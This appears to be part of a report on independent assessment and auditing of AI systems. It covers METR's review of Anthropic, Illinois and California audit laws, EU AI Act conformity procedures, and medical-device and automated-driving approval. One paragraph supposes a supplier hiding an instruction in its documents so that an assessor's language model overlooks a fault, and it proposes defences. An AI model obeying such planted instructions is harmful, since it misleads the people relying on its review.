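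*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. According to the public version, AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. Without access to the private version, outsiders could not have known how close the estimate was to the twofold limit.

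METR still depends on developers for access. It states on its website that companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have given it access to their models at no charge. A developer that dislikes METR's findings can decline the next assessment, whereas a plant in Gujarat could not refuse the auditor assigned to it.

METR's work was an independent evaluation, not a certification. It estimated a rate of progress, for which there was no agreed requirement, and did not state that Anthropic had met any requirement. The review of the risk report was closer to conformity assessment, because it examined the company's claims and a threshold the company had set. But "plausible" does not settle whether Anthropic crossed that threshold. An independent body would need a scheme written for frontier developers before it could certify the company.

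### State laws on AI auditors

Several American states have begun to regulate such assessments. In July 2026, Illinois became the first to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

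An Illinois audit will be closer to conformity assessment than METR's study, because the auditor will check compliance with legal duties. But the law requires each developer to write its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, so one company may set itself easier targets than another. The developer also hires the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The lower figure is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a single AAL-2 audit would cost, and at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the duty covers.

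In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on third-party assessment of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which can assess AI systems and models under a framework that Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes as voluntary. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls, processes or systems that companies need to comply with state law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that AB 1405 also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

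OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. This is a reasonable concern, since a developer might have to pay for different audits in different states. Waiting would also have a drawback, because Illinois will need competent auditors in 2028, a year before California has to open its register. Virginia has been more cautious and asked a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license AI auditors.

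### AI as a tool for assessors

Assessment bodies also use AI in their own work. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *AI for conformity assessments* that experts at a conference in Barcelona discussed how notified bodies and makers of healthcare products use AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise documents that are too sensitive for a developer to show to auditors directly. They also want to combine periodic in-depth assessments with continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a system's configuration. They warn that someone might tamper with the monitoring equipment, leading auditors to trust a false record.

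An assessor's choice of tools can also affect its independence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR received free tokens, a form of credit for using AI models, from Anthropic and used them mostly to analyse data. If METR used them on Claude, Anthropic's product helped process the evidence about Anthropic. METR could reduce this risk by repeating important analyses with another company's model or ordinary software.

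Similar problems could arise with the screening system. Suppose the supplier uses a language model to write its technical documents, and the certification body uses the same model to look for gaps in them. Both may overlook the same missing test. A dishonest supplier could also hide an instruction in the documents for the certification body's model to ignore a fault. The certification body could measure how many gaps the model misses by planting known ones in old files. Its staff could also read a random sample of files themselves to guard against hidden instructions.

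## The European Union's cross-sector procedures for high-risk AI

The certificates described so far are voluntary, but Article 16 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to complete a conformity assessment before selling the system or putting it into service. In the running example, the provider is the software firm that supplies the system for screening job applications, and the employers that use it are "deployers".

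The Act has two cross-sector procedures. Under *internal control* (Annex VI), the provider assesses its own system. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation of the AI system's design, data and tests.

No provider has to complete either procedure yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

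### Which procedure applies

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment (including screening job applications), essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Listed systems that profile people are always high-risk, so a supplier whose system scores job applicants cannot use this exemption.

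Article 43 determines the procedure.

| System | Procedure | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, including recruitment | Internal control, with or without harmonised standards | Provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider's choice of Annex VI or Annex VII | Provider or notified body |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | Annex VII | Notified body |
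| Biometrics that require Annex VII, for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions | Annex VII | Market surveillance authority |
| AI in products under the EU laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product law, extended to the AI Act's requirements | Depends on the product law |

The biometric systems on the list identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. *RIOT*, the film that responds to viewers' facial expressions, uses a system that infers emotions. Its makers would need a notified body to assess the system unless harmonised standards existed and they followed them in full, in which case they could assess it themselves. The Act therefore does not permanently require outside assessment, even for biometric systems.

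Oddly, when standards are missing, the provider of an emotion-recognition system needs an independent assessor, but the provider of a recruitment system has to interpret the law's general requirements alone. The recruitment provider cannot choose the Annex VII procedure instead. It may buy a voluntary certificate, but that does not replace internal control.

The special rule for police and migration authorities covers only biometric systems that have to go through Annex VII. The market surveillance authority, usually the national data protection authority, assesses these systems. For EU institutions, the assessor is the European Data Protection Supervisor. These assessors have no commercial reason to please the provider, but they may later have to take action against a system they approved. Other police and migration tools, such as one that estimates the security risk a traveller poses, go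 through internal control.

Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority may authorise a system for a limited period while the provider is still completing the assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In an urgent case, the police may start using the system before it is authorised. If the authority then refuses authorisation, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

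### Internal control of the screening system

In the first of Annex VI's three steps, the supplier verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It can use the European standard EN 18286 to do this.

Second, it examines the technical documentation to assess whether the screening system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, automatic logs, information for employers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds the supplier has defined in advance. The supplier might decide, for example, that the system may wrongly reject at most 1% of qualified applicants in each of four groups, and test the system on 1,196 applications. The Act gives no figure, so a competitor could choose a limit of 5% and argue that it is appropriate. If the competitor's system made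 no errors, 236 applications would be enough to show with the same confidence that it met this limit.

Third, the supplier verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. If the documentation states that staff removed photographs from the training data, someone has to check that the photographs are gone. A colleague from outside the development team would be the better choice, but Annex VI does not require one.

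After a positive result, the supplier signs an EU declaration of conformity, which is also a declaration in the ISO/IEC sense. It identifies the system and any standards the supplier applied, and states that the supplier issues it under its sole responsibility. Since the system processes personal data, the supplier must also declare that the system complies with EU data protection law. The supplier must keep the declaration for ten years.

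The supplier then adds the CE marking, which can be digital for an online service, for instance on the page where recruiters log in. If a notified body had taken part in the procedure, its identification number would follow the marking, so an employer can tell from the missing number that no notified body has assessed the screening system.

Finally, the supplier registers itself and the system in an EU database. The public entry includes the system's purpose, a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use, but not the technical documentation, which authorities can request. The instructions are more informative than the declaration because they must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. A rejected applicant could look up these figures, although the supplier will have measured them itself.

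The database is open to the public for most listed uses. Systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control, including biometric ones, go into a secure section that only authorities can see. Providers register critical infrastructure systems at national level.

### Examination by a notified body

A provider that needs an assessment under Annex VII can normally choose any notified body designated for its type of system. *Annex VII* divides the work into an assessment of the organisation and an assessment of each AI system.

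To have its organisation assessed, the provider submits its quality management documents, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each system. The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17 and gives its reasons. If the provider later plans to change the quality management system or the list, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether a reassessment is necessary.

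The provider applies separately for each system, and the notified body examines that system's technical documentation. It may ask for more evidence or further tests. The notified body must carry out adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's.

The notified body has much easier access to data than to models. Where relevant to its task, it receives full access to the training, validation and test data, through a remote connection if appropriate. To examine the trained model and its parameters, it must first exhaust all other reasonable means and then submit a reasoned request, and laws on trade secrets still apply. This order protects the provider's most valuable property. Without seeing the parameters, an assessor can measure how often an emotion-recognition system misreads older faces, but may be unable to find a hidden rule that the system applies only in rare situations.

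If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a *Union technical documentation assessment certificate*, which attests that the system itself conforms. The certificate is valid for up to four years for a listed use. The provider must still sign its own declaration and report changes that could affect conformity. The notified body decides whether those changes require a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

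The notified body also periodically audits the provider, which must grant access to the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems. During these audits, the notified body may test certified systems again.

Annex VII sets no minimum frequency for these audits and does not mention unannounced visits, which the EU added to its rules for medical devices after the PIP fraud. A notified body must run its own tests if it finds the provider's unsatisfactory. This improves on the rules under which TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP, but a notified body that accepts providers' tests too readily may never have to run its own.

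The provider usually also chooses and pays its assessor, as plants did under the old system in Gujarat. The provider must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body. It could still apply to a second body after a refusal, but Article 45 requires notified bodies to tell one another about refusals, which makes the first result harder to hide.

### The presumption of conformity

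Articles 8 to 15 contain general requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and harmonised standards should supply the technical detail. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which authorities can rebut with evidence.

If the supplier of the screening system follows a standard on data quality, it gains no presumption of conformity with the requirements on human oversight. A standard on accuracy might give a method for choosing a limit on wrongful rejections without setting one. The supplier could then choose a lenient limit and still benefit from the presumption.

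Standards are voluntary, so the supplier may use its own methods if it can show that they meet the requirements. The Act also contains a few narrower presumptions. Under Article 42, for example, a system trained and tested on data that reflect its intended setting is presumed to meet the requirement to take that setting into account. A supplier that trains and tests its system on applications for German office jobs and sells it for such jobs could rely on this. It would still have to examine the data for bias, because recruiters in that setting may have treated some applicants unfairly.

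If harmonised standards are late or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights, the Commission can write *common specifications*, which give the same presumption of conformity. It may do so only if it does not expect a suitable standard within a reasonable period. A provider that does not follow these specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

### The delayed standards

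In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. The request covers ten subjects, from risk management and data to conformity assessment. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed their first two deadlines, in April and August 2025. By October 2026, the Commission had cited only EN 18286, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

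EN 18286 does not give a provider a presumption that the AI system itself conforms. The 2026 amendment calls for standards that also give a presumption of conformity for providers' obligations, such as quality management, but it leaves the wording of the presumption in Article 40 unchanged. If the Commission has neither cited standards for the system itself nor issued common specifications by December 2027, every provider of a listed biometric system will need outside assessment.

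Because the standards have legal effect, it matters who writes them. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that standards organisations will have to make choices about fundamental rights as well as technical matters. For example, it is partly a political question whether a recruitment system must be tested separately for older women.

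Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It objected that the standards organisations disclose neither the affiliations of the experts who draft the standards nor the minutes of their meetings, and that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission had already defended the process in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), which describes transparency as a principle in CEN and CENELEC's mandatory code of conduct.

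In its reply to the inquiry, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). Seven of its officials observe the drafting committee but cannot vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. After the Commission cites a standard, member states and the European Parliament can object to it. However, the Commission may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements.

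These are real controls, but they mainly let the Commission check whether a draft matches the law, without showing the public whose interests shaped it. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, Commission staff replied that they held no documents containing them. Many of the people who understand AI testing work for companies, so their presence on the committee is neither surprising nor improper. Publishing affiliations would let outsiders judge whether that presence had influenced a particular choice, and would add little work to the drafting.

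The Ombudsman's inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Two days later, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho nevertheless called for greater transparency in the standards work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The rules may change more widely, since the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

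### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. They attributed the postponement to the lack of standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment frameworks. The postponement is 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products.

If a provider lawfully places a system on the market before the relevant new date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. This exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A supplier could therefore sell an unchanged version of its screening system after December 2027 without assessing it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Whether frequently updated software stays exempt will depend on which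 updates count as significant.

The amendment also clarifies that a notified body that already assesses products such as medical devices needs a second designation for AI. It can use a single application and a unified assessment if the product law provides for them. A body designated under several product laws has to apply only once for designation under the AI Act, and that designation covers all of those laws.

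In the meantime, notified bodies under product laws may assess high-risk AI in products covered by those laws if an authority has already checked their independence and competence against certain rules in the AI Act. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe the power to assess as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but Article 43 only sets a deadline for the application and does not state whether a body may continue while the authority considers it. This could matter because the deadline falls six months before the requirements for AI in regulated products begin to apply.

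The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now has exclusive responsibility for supervising most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It has the same responsibility for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. If any of these systems needs third-party assessment before sale, the AI Office is also responsible for that assessment. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The provider pays the notified body directly.

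This procedure will probably apply mainly to biometric systems, because they are the only listed use that can require a notified body and the rule for companies with their own models excludes regulated products. If the developer of a large language model sold its own recruitment system, the AI Office would supervise the system, but the developer would still assess it. For the few systems it covers, the procedure resembles part of the Gujarat reform, because the provider no longer hires its own assessor, although it still pays the fee. The Commission can also withdraw the delegation immediately if the notified body does poor work.

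### Notified bodies and costs

The rules for designating notified bodies under the AI Act have applied since August 2025. In the 2026 amendment, the legislators gave the slow establishment of assessment frameworks as a reason for delay, but they did not state how many bodies had been designated. Under Article 35, the Commission must publish a list of designated bodies and the activities each may perform.

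A long list of notified bodies could still have too few assessors for some types of AI, because each body can assess only what its designation covers. The amendment introduced eleven designation codes for product laws, three for biometric uses and eight for AI technologies. A body that assesses emotion recognition from faces would need the code for emotion recognition and one for systems that process images and video, so a body designated only for toys could not do this work. There is no code for recruitment because recruitment systems never need a notified body under the Act.

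Compliance cost estimates vary with what they include. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. The total of €9,000 to €14,500 is about 5% to 9% of the system's value. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional costs per system for certain high-risk systems. The two ranges may cover different systems and tasks, so the difference between them does not show that costs have risen.

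Neither range shows what a company without a quality management system would pay to build one. A study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated this cost at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. With three years' maintenance, the total would be about €407,000 to €544,000. A supplier with one high-risk product would pay the full amount for that product, while a supplier with ten would pay about €41,000 to €54,000 for each. A company that already has a good quality management system would only need to adapt it.

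The European Parliament and Council reduced the burden on smaller companies in 2026. Small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies may now meet some of the quality management requirements in a simplified way, an option previously limited to microenterprises. Somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, can also use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept.

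### Self-assessment for most listed uses

In seven of the eight listed areas, providers assess their own systems through internal control. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this feature of the draft law in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). A provider has a financial interest in passing the assessment, and for most listed uses no outsider has to examine the system before it affects people.

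According to the Act's recitals, the legislators limited third-party assessment to biometrics, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience mainly with product safety and the listed uses pose a different kind of risk. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission had also said that AI was changing quickly, that expertise in auditing it was only beginning to develop, and that strong enforcement after sale could complement internal checks.

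The shortage of expertise was a good reason in 2021 and remains a reasonable one, because assessors still lack agreed limits and a rushed assessment might give employers false confidence. But the argument also applies to biometrics, where the Act requires outside assessment when standards are missing. To justify treating biometrics differently, the legislators would have to show that biometric errors are more serious or that the available assessors can handle the number of biometric systems. Both may be true of facial recognition in public places. It is harder to see why emotion recognition in an interactive film needs more outside scrutiny than a system that decides who gets a job interview.

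Enforcement after sale can replace an independent assessment only if it works well. Authorities can fine a provider that breaches its duties up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a provider with a turnover of €8 million would face at most €240,000. If authorities detected one violation in ten, its expected fine would be no more than €24,000, about the bottom of the range that Mills reports for compliance costs. Authorities can also take the system off the market, which may deter the provider more than the fine.

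The EU has an advantage over New York, where officials do not know which employers use automated hiring tools. Providers must register most listed systems in a database, including those they consider exempt for posing no significant risk. Authorities can therefore see who has claimed an exemption and ask why. The 2026 amendment kept the duty to register but removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from the database, so the public will find it harder to challenge a doubtful claim. Authorities may still miss a provider that does not register at all.

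Authorities could use the database to choose systems for random checks. Suppose 400 recruitment systems are registered and an authority examines 20 each year. Each system would have a 19% chance of being checked within four years, the longest period for which a notified body's certificate for a listed use is valid. With 60 checks a year, the chance would rise to 48%. Random checks would require far fewer assessors than examining every system before sale, and suppliers could not choose who checked them. But an employer might use a faulty system for years before an authority checked it.

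The Commission can also extend Annex VII to other listed uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Random checks would provide evidence of how well internal control works, particularly if authorities repeated some of the suppliers' tests as well as reading their documents.

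## Sector-specific assessment in medicine, road transport and aviation

Medicine, road transport and aviation have rules older than the EU's AI Act, under which an outside body usually examines a risky product before it goes into use. Cars in the United States are the main exception. The AI Act, by contrast, has suppliers of recruitment software assess their own systems. Regulators developed the sector rules for hardware and conventional software and are now adapting them to machine learning.

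| Sector | Object | Assessor | Requirements | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, EU | Device and its maker's quality management system | Notified body, except for most low-risk devices | Safety and performance requirements in the Medical Device Regulation | Technical file, clinical evaluation, audits |
| Medical devices, US | Device | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Usually equivalence to a device already on sale | Comparison with that device, tests, sometimes clinical data |
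| Automated cars, UN Regulation | Vehicle type and its maker's safety management | National approval authority | UN Regulation on automated driving systems | Audit, safety case, tests, monitoring in service |
| Cars, US | Vehicle | Manufacturer | Federal safety standards | Manufacturer's own tests and analysis |
| Aviation, EU | Design organisation, aircraft type, licensed person | European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or a national authority | Airworthiness and licensing rules | Analysis, ground and flight tests, audits, examinations |

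### A scan reader under the EU Medical Device Regulation

Suppose a company develops software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist to review. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, the company first has to state the software's intended purpose, including the patients, the users and the decision it supports. Software for routine screening needs different evidence from software for women who have already found a lump.

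The purpose of medical software determines its risk class. Diagnostic software is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed cancer can be fatal, but a company whose software looks for cancer in scans might argue for class IIb because a radiologist also reads every scan. If the notified body disagrees, a national authority decides.

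The company also needs a quality management system and a technical file. The file describes the software and its risks and contains the tests and analyses that show how the software meets the Regulation's requirements.

The AI Act has no close counterpart to the clinical evaluation. Under EU guidance for software, the company has to show that the features the software is designed to detect are associated with cancer, that the software detects them reliably, and that its output is useful for the intended patients. The company can use published studies, data from an equivalent device or its own clinical investigation.

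Testing cancer-screening software on stored scans saves companies from having to enrol large numbers of women. If 5 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a study that needs 300 cancers has to enrol about 60,000 women, whereas a hospital archive may already hold 300 suitable scans with known outcomes. But a test on scans with a much higher proportion of cancers cannot show how the software affects a radiologist who normally sees one cancer in 200 scans.

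The notified body audits the company's quality management system and examines the technical file. It examines the file for every class III device, but for class IIb it generally examines the file for one representative device from each group of similar devices. The certificate lasts at most five years, and the notified body audits the company at least once a year. The company signs the declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and keeps collecting data on how the software performs. It must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if a patient has died.

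### Clearance by comparison in the United States

The US sorts medical devices into three risk classes, described in a notice in the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2025). Class I devices need to meet only general rules, class II devices must also meet "special controls" written for their type, and class III devices need premarket approval. Most AI that reads scans is in class II. In 2020 the FDA moved medical image analysers, which point out areas that a clinician may have missed, from class III to class II. One commenter on that order (Federal Register, 2020) wanted makers to collect data from clinical use so that the FDA could compare it with the results submitted before sale.

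The maker of a class II device usually submits a *510(k)*, named after a section of the law. The submission identifies a similar device already on the market, the *predicate*, and compares the two in intended use, design and performance. If the technologies differ, the maker must show that the differences do not make the new device less safe or effective. According to FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*, most devices cleared this way need no clinical data. A device with no suitable predicate can go through the more demanding De Novo procedure. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list had come through the 510(k) route by the end of 2025.

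Comparison saves makers from proving again what is already known about a type of device, but small losses can add up. Suppose the first device finds 90% of cancers and the FDA accepts a successor that finds 88%. If each new device becomes the predicate for the next and the FDA accepts the same two-point loss each time, the fifth successor would find only 80%, although it closely resembles the fourth.

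Special controls can prevent this kind of decline. For software that characterises suspicious lesions, the federal rules in the eCFR require the maker to test whether the device improves readers' performance. Radiologists in these studies typically read the same scans with and without the software, so the maker has to compare it with unaided doctors as well as with another product.

### Clinical studies and recalls of cleared devices

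Researchers know more about AI medical devices in the United States than in Europe because the FDA publishes an *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that Europe has no comparable public list. The FDA's list is incomplete because the agency finds devices mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms. The list also leaves out devices whose summaries have not yet appeared.

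Windecker and colleagues examined all 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%), stated that there was none for 218 (24.1%), and did not mention the subject for the other 180. Only 53 devices (about 6%) had a study identified as prospective or randomised, meaning that researchers planned it before collecting the data. For about half of the 505, the summary did not give the study's design. Fewer than a third of the 505 had results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age.

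Published research often has the same gap. A 2026 review, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, found 545 validation studies of radiology products. Only 77 of them gave both the number of patients in a demographic group and the product's performance for that group.

Two studies examined whether devices without clinical evidence are more likely to be recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 903 devices. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one.

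This threefold difference shrinks after accounting for other features of the devices. Makers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of the software-only devices. In Ren and colleagues' model, a typical combined device with no reported safety problems has a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it has no clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it has one. The uncertainty ranges, 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%, largely overlap. The researchers also linked missing information about clinical studies to a higher risk of recall, but the range for that estimate includes the possibility of no effect.

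In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found a stronger link between recalls and a lack of reported clinical validation. They matched 950 listed devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that makers had recalled 60 (6.3%). The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. They adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether a device included hardware, so the estimate may partly reflect hardware faults rather than untested algorithms.

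The 60 devices had 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a device and a recall number as one event. Of these events, 43% occurred within a year of clearance, which suggests that the FDA's review missed problems that became apparent in use.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because someone has to notice a fault first, so a little-used device that misses many cancers may never be recalled. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead these companies to launch products too early. Another possible reason is that their products have more users, who find more faults.

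In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the devices on the market by December 2025 to registered trials. Three of these trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy.

The title overstates what the search could establish. The researchers looked for trial numbers in the FDA's summaries and ran an automated search of medical publications, so they could have missed a trial that a summary did not mention. Windecker and colleagues had examined a shorter list of devices and found 53 with prospective or randomised studies, although not all such studies are registered. Even if there were really ten times as many outcome trials, they would cover only about 2% of the devices.

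### The FDA's refusal to exempt radiology software

In 2025 the radiology company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt four types of image-reading software from the 510(k) procedure. To qualify, a maker would have needed at least one earlier clearance for related software and a plan for monitoring the new device after sale. The FDA would have relied on confidence in the maker instead of reviewing each product, much as a buyer might rely on a supplier's management-system certificate.

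The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption on 1 April 2026. As Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency did not accept that clearance of one device shows that a company can competently develop the next. Software that finds suspicious areas needs different data and tests from software that estimates how likely an area is to be cancer. The FDA also pointed to one category of image-reading software in which it had put every submission over several years on hold, each time partly because of shortcomings in the test methods or results. Many of the makers already had a clearance for similar software.

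These holds are useful evidence that independent review finds problems that manufacturers miss or leave uncorrected. However, the figures come from an agency defending its own role, and a hold may mean only that a test was poorly described, not that the device was unsafe.

Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. The FDA replied that a radiologist often cannot tell from a mammogram whether the software is right, because finding out may require a biopsy. It suggested that makers instead seek advance approval for planned changes.

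### Type approval and the UN rules on automated driving

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a national authority has to approve a vehicle type before its maker can sell it. A technical service, usually a testing organisation, examines sample vehicles. The authority also checks that the factory can build every vehicle to the approved design, and the maker then declares that each one matches it. Countries that have joined a 1958 UN agreement accept one another's approvals under the UN Regulations they apply.

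A short, fixed test works well for brakes, because a tester can measure the stopping distance at a given speed. Driving has no comparable test. If an authority published a list of 50 manoeuvres, a company could train its software to perform those 50 and still sell a car that failed at an unusual junction.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

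The forum adopted two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval under the 1958 agreement, and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to the proposal published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China. Each country puts this text into effect through its own legal process, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A UN official quoted in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) lists six major markets, including the United States and China, as having endorsed the rules, but endorsement does not make the rules law in those countries.

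An automated driving system must pose no unreasonable risk. The draft UNECE regulation of January 2026 also required it to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). To assess this, the rules combine several kinds of evidence rather than setting a maximum number of crashes per million kilometres.

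An audit examines the maker's safety management system, which UN News (2026) reports must cover the driving system's whole life cycle. Auditors might check who can stop a software release and how engineers learn of a near miss.

The maker also writes a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the driving system is safe enough for its intended use. For a driverless taxi, the argument might include the claim that the car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. The maker would support this with data on how far away the sensors detect people, the car's braking distance and its speed beside parked vehicles. An assessor can challenge each step, for example by asking whether the sensor data include children or heavy rain. A safety case can leave out a hazard that nobody thought of. In the San Francisco accident described earlier, the Cruise taxi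 hit the pedestrian and then dragged her while pulling over. A safety case that covered only collision avoidance would not have addressed the dragging.

Tests supply much of the evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual tests, track tests and tests on real roads. A simulator can run the scene with the van a million times with small variations, but if it represents wet roads badly, every run contains the same mistake. The maker must therefore show that the simulator is credible, for instance by repeating some scenes on a track with a dummy. Road tests add situations that the engineers did not plan, but they are too short to measure rare accidents.

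Test drives are far too short to show that a driving system causes no more fatal crashes than human drivers. If human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million kilometres, test cars would have to cover about 300 million kilometres without one to show with 95% confidence that the system's rate is no higher. A hundred cars that each drove 100,000 kilometres a year would need 30 years. A fleet of 10,000 taxis in service, driving the same distance per car, would need less than four months.

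The rules therefore require makers to monitor their vehicles in service, report on their performance and fit equipment that stores driving data. The draft guidance also covers "reportable occurrences", according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary. Monitoring provides the evidence that is missing before approval, but passengers and other road users bear the risk while makers collect that evidence.

Judging a safety case takes more expertise than measuring a stopping distance, and two authorities may reach different conclusions about the same safety case. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply the Regulation would normally have to accept the more lenient authority's approval.

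### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. They must ensure that a car meets federal safety standards before selling it, but they do not need federal approval of the design. In ISO/IEC terms, this "certification" is a declaration. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can buy cars and test them, investigate defects and order recalls. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless vehicles.

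The federal standards cover things such as brakes, lights and crash protection, not how well software drives. A maker can therefore truthfully certify that a car meets them even if its software handles junctions badly. The agency could still order a recall if it considered the software an unreasonable safety risk.

Self-certification suits cars better than it suits screening systems, because crashes are hard to hide. It also lets companies introduce improvements without waiting for an authority to approve them. But the authority may learn of a serious fault only after someone has been hurt.

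The Global Technical Regulation will not fit easily into this system. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be practicable and stated in objective terms, so that a maker can know before sale whether its car complies, but whether a safety case is convincing is a matter of judgement. The United States could require makers to prepare a safety case and keep it ready for inspection, but that would only require them to document safety, without setting a test that a car passes or fails.

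### How aviation approves companies, aircraft and people

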